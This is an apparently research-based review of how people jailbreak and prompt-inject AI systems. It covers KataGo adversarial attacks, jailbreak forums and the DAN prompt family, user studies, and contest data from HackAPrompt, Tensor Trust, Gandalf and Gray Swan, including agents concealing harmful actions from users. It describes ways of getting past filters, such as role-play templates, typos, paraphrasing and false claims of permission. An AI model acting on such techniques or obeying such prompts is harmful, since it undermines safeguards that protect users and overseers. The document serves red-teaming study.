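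| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, the adversary set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture, and KataGo made this mistake despite having trained with the rule. More search by KataGo made this attack much weaker but had less effect on the ring attacks. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, but this did not stop the next adversary.

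Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* gives win rates of 91%, 81% and 78% against the three defenses. These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the first two are from games with 512 visits and the third is from games with 65,536. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so that defense did protect against one attacker. The final adversary in the series overcame the defense with about a quarter of the computing power spent on the defended program.

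The nine rounds also show why this kind of training is slow. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so KataGo trained against only a few. It learned to beat each of them almost every time but did not learn the general idea behind them. The new rings differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside, which hardly matter to a human player. Novices can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation.

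The vision transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the main cause. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gains nothing in training from building rings or defending against them. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem. They also cite a program that combined both kinds of network and evaluated ring positions better than a convolutional one, but still got some wrong.

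A human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand, including those against the May 2024 version of KataGo and the vision transformer. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, since resisting any one known attack is easy, or updating a program while someone is still learning to exploit it. Updates would help an online Go service more than a downloadable program, because an attacker with a downloaded copy can keep practicing against the old version. The ring attack has already worked on programs the adversary never trained against.

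## Jailbreak communities and public chatbots

A public chatbot can change for everyone overnight, unlike a downloaded copy of KataGo. When a jailbreak stops working, people who want another have to write a new one, adapt an old one or find out what others are using. In 2023 many of them did this on fairly open forums, where researchers could see when each prompt appeared and test it later.

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, collected from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. Users had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of the other prompts. Many were templates that cast the chatbot as a character without rules and left a space where the user could insert any request.

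### Regulars, one-time posters and readers

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared a jailbreak only once. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that most posters were amateurs, which is a reasonable guess, although an account doesn't show its owner's job. Only 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The busiest user posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

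The size of the jailbreak community depends mostly on whether one counts inventors, posters or readers. Far more people read jailbreaks than post them. The Reddit section r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but its jailbreaks came from only 183 accounts. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues estimated that the active group on Twitter was at most a dozen people, who traded ideas in group chats. That estimate dates from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release and covers only the people this participant knew.

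Many interview participants mentioned worry as well as curiosity and fun. One wanted the public to see that a clever opponent could easily break the models, whatever their developers believed. Another hoped that the hobby would lead to a job. People were also careful about credit, and the writer of a blog post about jailbreaks insisted that most of its examples came from other people.

Such posts help spread ideas, but the most reliable jailbreaks don't necessarily get the most attention. One participant's tweet, which reached some 100,000 people, showed ChatGPT rewriting a pop song in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, which was funny but not much of an attack. Most findings circulated as screenshots, and a screenshot of one reply can't show how often a prompt works. The same problem affects public claims to have jailbroken much newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.

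Professionals learned from the hobbyists too. A member of a corporate red team said the team had started with a formal method from academic research. For the next systems, it started over and collected tricks, as Twitter users had been doing for months.

### How beginners and experienced users attack

Forum posts show finished prompts but not the failed attempts behind them. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded such attempts in an experiment with 92 people who had all used ChatGPT before. Each participant worked alone and had unlimited attempts to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10. The researchers called them novices and the others experts. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help writing the prompts.

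Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking for the story directly, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these requests failed. Then 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these attempts also failed. Forty-one experts imitated existing jailbreaks, often using the same keywords and character names. The experts generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices never got past a refusal.

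Imitation gave the experts a better start, but the novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because the novices knew fewer examples to copy. Some novices presented the fake story as a way to keep someone safe, a pattern the researchers had not found among 448 jailbreaks they had collected online. A crowd of only imitators might have missed this idea, which got a detailed answer at least once for everyone who tried it.

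Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.12), though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. One participant passed the target's replies to a second chatbot and let it revise the prompt, which is similar to the automated loop that Nasr and colleagues describe. Yu and colleagues then built a program that worked in a similar way and gave it 766 failed attempts. The program rewrote each one up to 100 times and turned 729 of them into prompts that produced fake news.

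The task was probably easy, since requests for misinformation got more detailed answers than any other kind when the researchers tested the 448 online jailbreaks. Participants also rated their own expertise, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people search than of how often they would succeed today.

### From Discord to the open web

Shen and colleagues first grouped the 1,405 prompts by similarity to trace how jailbreaks spread. They measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked pairs with a similarity above 0.5, and used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked prompts. This produced 131 clusters, which they called "communities", although the members are prompts rather than people.

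| | Families with fewer than nine prompts | Larger families |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all families | 91% | 9% |
| Average number of sources | 2 | 7 |
| Average number of accounts | 2 | 24 |
| Average time over which people shared them | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people share working prompts more widely and write variants of them, while prompts that fail soon disappear. This may be part of the explanation, but a family with many prompts is also more likely to include both early and late prompts by chance. Their tests showed only a small difference in effectiveness. On an early version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the 11 main families got an answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for prompts from smaller families.

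A new family of jailbreak prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites 23 days later on average. The oldest large family began with "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character that supposedly doesn't have to follow the chatbot's rules. It appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other parts of Reddit and Discord about a month later. From September 2023, at least three-quarters of new jailbreaks came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish prompts. Some users there combined a jailbreak with a model and offered the result as a service, so visitors didn't have to enter the prompt themselves.

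Some groups tried to keep their prompts from spreading. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. In the Discord comments, Shen and colleagues found explicit requests not to post the prompts on public platforms, where developers might detect them. Secrecy should make a jailbreak last longer, as it does with game cheats, but fewer people then test it and write variants.

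Secrecy also makes public collections incomplete. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so their data omits groups that admit only people they know. It is unclear whether the more private prompts work better. Discord supplied a third of all the jailbreaks, but eight of the 16 prompts from smaller families that succeeded more than 95% of the time. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

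More recent research by Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats, describes how jailbreakers use different platforms for different tasks. According to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They use X mainly for promotion, though the researcher, Ryan Aliapoulios, called this part more interpretation than data. The article describes the ecosystem as vast but doesn't give the number of participants, so the account figures from 2023 are firmer evidence of its size.

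The sellers of jailbroken access are professionals. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reports on Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that advertises to cybercriminals and publishes five price levels. According to research by the security company ThreatDown, the service resells jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Its customers don't need to know how the jailbreak works, just as a cheat seller's customers don't need to understand the cheat.

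### Voting on prompts

The website JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024, sorted dozens of jailbreaks by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), which gave newcomers a way to choose among them. People submitted prompts, the site briefly checked them, and registered users could vote and later change their votes. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) gathered 188 archived copies of the site's data from 2023 and used the votes on 76 jailbreaks to simulate which ones people might have used each day.

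The votes don't show who actually used a prompt, so Piet and colleagues assumed two types of user. Novices want something that works and mostly come across well-known prompts, so they choose by total votes. Experienced users follow current discussions and choose by recent growth. If the site lists *m* prompts, and prompt *i* has *v*ᵢ net votes and gains *g*ᵢ votes a day, the chances that a user picks it are:

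Novice: *v*ᵢ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₘ)

Experienced user: *g*ᵢ / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ)

Negative values count as zero, so experienced users never pick a prompt that is losing votes.

Suppose the site lists only two prompts. Prompt A is old and famous, with 900 votes, and gains 2 more each day. Prompt B is new, with 100 votes, and gains 18 more each day. On day 10 the chatbot's developer patches A, which then loses 10 votes a day, while B still gains 18.

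| Day | Votes for A | Votes for B | Novices who pick A | Experienced users who pick A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 10, just after the patch | 920 | 280 | 77% | 0% |
| 20 | 820 | 460 | 64% | 0% |
| 33 | 690 | 694 | 50% | 0% |

At the start, 90% of novices pick A and 90% of experienced users pick B. Experienced users drop A as soon as it begins to lose votes, but half of the novices are still trying it 23 days after it stopped working. Without the patch, the two prompts would have drawn level on day 50. Patching the most popular prompt can therefore stop many novices for weeks, while most experienced users in this example are already using another. Piet and colleagues gave the two types equal weight in their simulation, but the real proportions may have been very different.

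Voting probably selects only weakly for effective prompts. A voter may have tried a prompt on only one request. JailbreakChat also showed the most popular prompts first, which gave them the best chance of getting more votes, while a better new prompt started near the bottom. Yu and colleagues excluded prompts with negative votes from their collection, but the chatbots they tested still refused more than 70% of the time.

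### Small changes and large updates

People change the prompts they copy, but many of the changes make little difference. Yu and colleagues took the most effective of their 448 jailbreaks and altered one part at a time. Renaming the character the chatbot plays had little effect, which fits the many variants of DAN that differ only in the name. Removing the passages that described the character as immoral, or those that forbade refusals, cut the success rate almost in half.

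Jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates. It is uncertain whether the extra length helped. Yu and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation between length and success (0.21). Shen and colleagues found a similar correlation (0.16), but they tested only 55 prompts, too few to rule out chance. Writers may have kept adding text after refusals without knowing which additions mattered.

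OpenAI's updates could affect a jailbreak prompt's success much more than its wording did. Shen and colleagues tested the 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 main families, on three versions of GPT-3.5. They used 390 questions from areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and repeated each one five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of responses that answered the question.

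| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Main families: average | Main families: best prompt | Smaller families: average | Smaller families: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak prompt that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues therefore suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves. On average, requests now succeeded much less often with a jailbreak prompt than without one.

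Rewording can defeat a safeguard that reacts to familiar wording. Random typos in 10% of the words raised the best result among the main families from 47.7% to 85.7%, and automatic paraphrasing also helped. On average, fewer than ten rewrites were enough to beat the original prompt's success rate.

The update still made it much harder to find a good prompt by trying the available ones. With the March version, 50 of the 129 prompts from smaller families succeeded more than 80% of the time. Someone trying them in random order would have needed two or three tries on average to find one of these. With the November version, only three did that well, and the search would have taken about 33 tries.

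Piet and colleagues found more gradual change when they tested software that detects jailbreaks. A detector trained on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained a detector every week on its own labels, without more human labeling, it missed only 0.3% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. This suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, but the resemblance is partly a result of the study's method. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were repeated draws from the same 76 prompts, and the novice rule keeps popular old prompts in use. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector.

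Inie told Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to transfer to other models and tends to go out of date, but the underlying strategies last longer. The interviews from 2022 and 2023 yielded 12 such strategies, including persuasion, fiction and imagined worlds with different rules. A community can therefore still know how to write new prompts after one update breaks nearly all of its working ones.

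### Do communities find strong attacks?

Shen and colleagues tested 55 community jailbreak prompts from 2023 on the March version of GPT-3.5. Fifteen succeeded more than 95% of the time, and five of those did so on GPT-4 as well. The earliest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, found far lower success rates. They gathered 198 prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models. The success rate, here the share of all tests that produced harmful content, was 2.0% overall, 0.6% for GPT-4.5 and 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

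Part of the gap comes from comparing the best prompts with an average. The average success rate in the March 2023 tests was 68.5%, and even that figure includes many questions, such as requests for legal or financial advice, that GPT-3.5 usually answered without a jailbreak. On questions about illegal activity, jailbreaks raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

Yu and colleagues found lower rates for the prompts they collected. Between 20% and 29% of attempts succeeded, depending on the type of prompt, even though the models dated from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2) and any reply except a refusal counted as a success. Only four of the 448 prompts both worked more than half the time on average and drew reasonably detailed answers.

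Collections also contain prompts that were never meant for general use. Piet and colleagues checked 2,674 entries labelled as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data and found that only about 940 (35%) were universal jailbreaks. Many of the others were long role-play stories meant to get explicit content from weakly protected models. Such a story may work well for that purpose but fail when a researcher attaches an unrelated question to it.

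Patching could explain much of the remaining gap. The November 2023 update alone cut the average from 68.5% to 10.3% with the same prompts and questions, and developers had more than a year after that to improve the models Gasmi and colleagues tested. The effect of stale prompts is harder to judge, because a prompt posted in 2025 may be a copy of a much older one. Anthropic released the Claude 4 models in May 2025, at the end of the collection period, so few of the prompts could have been written for them. Yet the prompts succeeded most often against these models out of the nine tested, so a mismatch between old prompts and new models can't be the whole explanation.

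The method of measurement probably also matters a great deal. Gasmi and colleagues automatically rewrote every prompt in 71 ways, including translations, encodings and emotional appeals, and averaged the results. Many of these rewrites may have made a good prompt worse. The most successful one, an emotional appeal, worked in 4.9% of tests, while a simple letter-substitution cipher worked in 1.2%. Another 44.9% of all responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant. Gasmi and colleagues did not count these as successes, but Yu and colleagues would have counted at least some of them.

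An average of 2.0% is also consistent with very different situations. Four of the 198 prompts could have worked every time while the rest never did, or every prompt could have worked once in 50 tries. The communities would have found four excellent attacks in the first case and none in the second.

Gasmi and colleagues also report success rates of 11.3% for prompts they rated as low-risk and 16.9% for those they rated as moderate-risk, which do not fit an overall average of 2.0%. These rates come from 22,152 tests, exactly one-ninth of the 199,368 they ran. They may have counted a rewritten prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models, but they do not say so.

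The 2023 data therefore support the claim that communities find strong attacks, but only for their best prompts. The 2025 data show that a random forum prompt, after a random rewrite, rarely worked on that year's models. They do not show how well the best prompts worked when someone adapted them to one model, which is closer to what the 28 long-term accounts did in 2023.

Criminals may not need elaborate jailbreaks. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* quotes an August 2026 analysis by the security research group Cisco Talos, which had recovered logs of prompts from attackers' computers. Most of the time, the attackers claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Developers can't block this claim as easily as they can block the wording of a famous jailbreak, because honest security testers make it too.

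## Prize contests and public jailbreak games

Unlike a jailbreak forum, a contest gives everyone the same goals, success criteria and deadline. Contestants can compare scores and quickly see whether a change to an attack has helped, and organizers get a record of failed attempts too. Contests attract amateurs, students and security professionals, but published figures rarely separate these groups.

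### The early games

HackAPrompt, an online contest in 2023, drew over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the organizers' paper, describes ten challenges. In each, a language model had instructions for an ordinary task, such as translation, and contestants had to make it output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. A practice page showed them the model's reply, the token count, and the model's full instructions with their own text inserted. Someone attacking a public chatbot normally can't see its instructions.

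To get onto the leaderboard, contestants submitted one prompt per challenge, and could do so up to 500 times a day. Each successful prompt earned a score:

score = *m* × *d* × (10,000 − *t*)

Here *d* is the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10, and *t* is the length of the prompt in tokens. The multiplier *m* was 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other two models. A 500-token prompt that solved a challenge of difficulty 3 on ChatGPT therefore earned 2 × 3 × 9,500 = 57,000 points. (The published formula has 100,000 instead of 10,000, but the worked example uses 10,000.)

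The scoring affected where people put their effort. GPT-3 received only 10% of the practice prompts, although the organizers had expected it to be the most popular target because it had fewer defenses than ChatGPT and was the default on the practice page. ChatGPT, which earned double points, received 49%, and the third model, which had a separate $2,000 prize, received 41%. The length penalty, which Nasr and colleagues also used in their later contest, led people to shorten their prompts just before the deadline.

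Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input. People also made fewer attempts at it, probably because they could rarely tell whether they were getting closer.

Tensor Trust, another game from 2023, let players write defenses as well as attacks. Each player had a bank account guarded by a language model, which was supposed to grant access only to someone with the right code. Attackers could see the model's replies but not the defender's instructions, and a successful attacker stole part of the defender's money. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) published 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses from the game in *Tensor Trust*. Only 55% of the attacks had distinct wording. Some repetition was useful to players, because sending the same text to another account tests whether it works there too. But top-ranked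 players also kept using old attacks on weakly defended accounts until the organizers restricted what they could send to lower-ranked players.

The game also spread successful attacks automatically, since players could study the attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts and reuse parts of them. Over nine weeks, the most common approach changed from direct requests to a particular role-play, and then to a rare token that the model handled strangely. Someone outside the game had already published the token, but players discovered that it made attacks stronger.

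In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a language model to reveal a password. They see either the model's reply or a refusal, and can easily verify a success because they have the password. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, released 279,000 attacks from the game. They argue that the usual attack success rate doesn't account for persistence, and propose measuring the share of attackers who never succeed. If a defense has an independent 97% chance of blocking each attempt, it stops 74% of attackers who give up after 10 attempts but only 5% of those who make 100. Pfister and colleagues found that it helps to take a user's earlier attempts into account, for example by limiting how many suspicious messages one session may contain.

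### Agents as targets

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, has run larger contests on its website, the Arena. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, contestants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as databases and shopping sites. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the contestant had to obtain another patient's data.

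Contestants could not see the models' names. An automated judge ruled quickly on their attempts, and they could appeal to human experts. A prize pool of $171,800 rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. New scenarios appeared every week. Contestants caused over 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed repeatedly.

The published success rate of 12.7% is the number of successes divided by the number of sessions, and a session could include several attempts. The rate per attempt was about 3.4%, or 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts. The rate per session was 5.7% when contestants talked to the agent directly and 27.1% when they used prompt injection. Contestants used the two methods on partly different tasks, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

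The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack per scenario worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the share approached 100% for most models. Attacks found on the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models, and related models tended to have the same weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one Gemini model and 33% on two models from other companies.

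These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. The contestants needed about 29 attempts per success to build that collection, and anyone who obtains it can skip most of the search.

### Why one contest has two success rates

A later Gray Swan contest dealt only with prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, not reveal this in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, they had to get the agent to mark an urgent email as read and leave it out of its summary.

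A contestant could try an attack in a chat, read the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging if it looked promising. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model usually rated how well the reply concealed it. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes from 464 people.

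- Successes per chat: 8,648 / 271,588 = 3.2%
- Successes per submission: 8,648 / 67,634 = 12.8%
- Chats per person: 271,588 / 464 = 585

The rate per submission is four times as high because contestants submitted only a quarter of their chats, after seeing what the agent had done. The rate per chat better measures how much searching a success took. It may be slightly too low because nobody judged the 204,000 chats that contestants didn't submit, but they had good reason to submit anything that seemed to work.

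Even so, 87% of the submissions failed. In HackAPrompt, 83.2% of submitted prompts succeeded, compared with 7.7% of practice prompts. HackAPrompt contestants could see whether the model had printed the required phrase, so they rarely needed to submit a prompt that failed. Contestants in the newer contest also had to predict how another model would rate the concealment, which is harder than checking for a phrase.

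The table compares the three prize contests. The HackAPrompt figures are for practice prompts, and the last two rows show the prize money per participant and per success.

| | HackAPrompt, 2023 | Agent contest, 2025 | Prompt injection contest, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | over 2,800 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 560,161 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 43,295 | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
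| Successes per attempt | 7.7% | about 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Attempts per person | about 200 | about 900 | 585 |
| Prize money | $37,500 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per person | about $13 | about $86 | about $86 |
| Prize money per success | $0.87 | about $2.80 | $4.63 |

A few dollars per success is cheap for the organizers, but that figure excludes contestants' time, much of it unpaid, and the cost of running the models. The table also can't show whether models have become safer, because the tasks changed between contests. The newest contest also required concealment and let contestants see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

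Success also depended heavily on the model. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of chats with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% with Claude Opus 4.5, so a success took about 12 chats on Gemini and 200 on Opus. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, those found on Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks didn't always work a second time even on the model where contestants had found them, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

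### A few people made most of the attempts

The average of 585 chats per person describes almost nobody. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the chats, and for about the same share of the submissions and successes. That works out as follows:

| | 50 most active | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
| Successes per person | about 150 | 2 or 3 |
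| Successes per chat | about 3% | about 3% |

The most active people therefore had many more successes in total, but apparently not a higher success rate per chat. They may still have been more skilled than the others, because they may have moved on to harder models and scenarios after finishing the easy ones, and 88% is approximate for all three counts. But persistence clearly explains much of their lead. Over the two main weeks, 4,800 chats come to about 340 a day, so some of them must have worked very long hours or used software.

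The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants didn't seem to run out of attacks. But any change in wording counted as a new attack. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly the same text. They found that one person had used a single template, which presented the situation as a simulation, in 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Three of the next four templates also came from one person each.

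Counting successes can thus exaggerate how many weaknesses a contest has found. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a related problem for defenders, in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may just repeat the same attack.

In September 2025, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, and the training site Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 tasks, each counted only once. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 213 of the 217 active players (98%) solved the first task, but only 74 (34%) solved the last, which had several layers of defense. Active players were defined as those who had solved at least one task, which largely explains the 98% rate on the first and easiest task. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first task and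 15% solved the last.

The median active player solved 10 of the 11 tasks, and 72 players solved them all. Nobody could build a large lead by solving the same task hundreds of times, so success looks much less concentrated than in Gray Swan's contest. The first success came a median of 19 minutes after a player first opened a task.

The gap between stronger and weaker players was wider on the last task. Of the 93 players who solved fewer than ten tasks, 46 tried it and only one succeeded. Of the 124 who solved ten or more, all tried it and 73 succeeded. Part of this gap arises because solving the last task counted toward the ten. Still, 51 players who had solved at least ten other tasks failed on it, so experience with simple defenses was often not enough.

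### What more people add

Bug bounties provide longer records of what happens when more people search. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* analyzed 35 programs on HackerOne's website and found that the number of bugs grew slightly faster than the number of researchers:

bugs found ∝ (number of researchers)^1.10

A program with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bug reports. Programs with many easy bugs probably attract more researchers, which may explain part of this correlation.

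In the paper's figures, returns also diminished steeply for individual researchers within one program. Each time the number of bugs doubled, only about 28% as many researchers reached it. Those who did earned about 2.6 times as much in total, so the expected payoff (the share of researchers times their earnings) fell by about 27%. Across all programs together, the expected payoff rose by about 14% with each doubling, so researchers did better by moving to a new program than by continuing to search an old one.

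They did move, and a typical program received most of its reports within weeks of its launch. The fitted trend implies that week ten brought about 40% as many reports as week one. The paper recommends spending more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping people who have already done well, and drawing attention to major software updates, when there is something new to find. Gray Swan's weekly release of new scenarios probably helps to keep contestants searching because it also gives them something new to find.

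The prompt injection contest doesn't necessarily contradict this advice. Its 50 most active people kept producing successes at least partly because the organizers counted every new wording, whereas a bug bounty normally pays only the first person to report a bug. If the contest had counted only new templates, the most active contestants might have shown diminishing returns as well. The simulation template also shows the value of recruiting widely. One person supplied this attack, which worked in about half of the scenarios, and the organizers could hardly have predicted who that would be.

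### When contestants can see each other's work

Most jailbreak contests don't show contestants each other's attacks, so they provide little evidence of how attackers copy each other. Programming contests provide better data on copying. Between 1998 and 2012, the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long contests, with an average of about 120 participants, who wrote programs to solve a hard computing problem. The company scored each entry and published its code, which anyone could copy and change. The prizes were small, such as a T-shirt, and people mainly competed for reputation.

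*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) compared all 47,967 contest entries. Half were more than 90% similar to the leading entry at the time. Only about 6% of entries took the lead, and among those, small changes to the previous leader outnumbered radically different programs by 16 to 1. Among all entries the ratio was only 2 or 3 to 1, so radically different programs were much less likely than small changes to take the lead.

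When a radical attempt took the lead, it improved the score by an average of 0.0033 on a common scale, about 11 times the average of 0.0003 for a successful small change. Sixteen small changes would then add 0.0048, and one radical attempt 0.0033. By this rough estimate, radical attempts made up 6% of the successful entries but contributed about 40% of the progress. The improvements varied greatly between entries, so the exact share is uncertain.

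Copying let the group combine ideas that no single contestant had all of. Successful entries contained code first written by an average of 19 people, although most contestants copied from only a few recent entries. But copying also made entries more alike as a contest went on, and Miu and colleagues warn that a group can keep refining a mediocre approach because it has already put so much work into it.

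In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), the same researchers studied the individual contestants. About 30% submitted only one entry, and 22% took the lead at least once. On average, the leaders submitted ten times as many entries as the others, although 8% of the leaders took the lead with their only entry. Contestants who always copied or always wrote something new rarely led, and the most successful did some of both.

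Reputation also affected copying: participants copied more from people who had taken the lead before, even when a better entry was available. A similar habit in jailbreak communities would add to the advantage that popular prompts already have on voting sites.

The comparison with jailbreaks is limited because a programming score shows even tiny improvements, so a small change to a good entry carries little risk, while an attacker often learns much less from a failed jailbreak. Tensor Trust most resembles the programming contests because defenders could see and reuse successful attacks. As in those contests, most players switched to one approach at a time.

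The programming contests also suggest a way to limit premature copying. From 2004 on, contestants couldn't see each other's entries for the first two days, and their programs were very different from one another. MathWorks then published the code. A jailbreak contest could likewise have contestants work independently at first, then let everyone build on the best attacks. This would test how much sharing helps, though the organizers would have to keep dangerous attacks out of public view.

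### A smaller pool of capable people

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, believes that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). He attributes this to a change in the targets. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended ones within about a day. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Now the targets are agents, and setting up an attack, for example by hiding text on a website that the agent will visit, takes much more technical skill.

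The Arena's community on the chat platform Discord grew to about 15,000 people. Fredrikson says that membership hasn't fallen but would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people involved. Membership is a weak measure of participation, and far fewer people entered either of the contests in the table.

The number of contestants fell from almost 2,000 in the agent contest to 464 in the next one. This seems to support Fredrikson, but lower prizes could also explain the drop without any loss of capable people. The prize pool shrank from $171,800 to $40,000, and prize money per person was about $86 both times. The newer contest was also shorter and covered only one type of attack. Two contests are far too few to establish that lower prizes caused the drop.

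In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a $300,000 prompt injection contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. If turnout depends mainly on prize money, this contest should attract many more people than the last one, but turnout should stay low if the technical difficulty now keeps amateurs away.

Fredrikson also says that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. The new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and it gives certificates to people who complete training. Participants can also be invited to work on real tests for clients, so some of the most successful amateurs may soon become professionals.

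Gray Swan has a commercial interest in both claims. AI developers pay the company for testing, and skilled attackers are worth more if they are scarce. The company also needs newcomers because, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its public contests supply the attacks it uses to test models. The tracker counts 19 such contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The claim that attacks on agents take more skill is plausible, but the Arena handles much of the setup for contestants, who could type an attack into a web page in the 2025 and 2026 contests. An amateur who attacks a real agent has to do that setup alone or with help from an AI model.

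## People and automated attacks on the same targets

A contest between people doesn't show whether a program would have done better against the same targets. Two large studies compared people with automated attacks and reached seemingly opposite results. In the experiment by Nasr and colleagues, contestants and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios. The contestants broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a public hacking website where people who used automation succeeded 69.5% of the time, and people who worked by hand succeeded 47.6% of the time.

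### Twelve defenses

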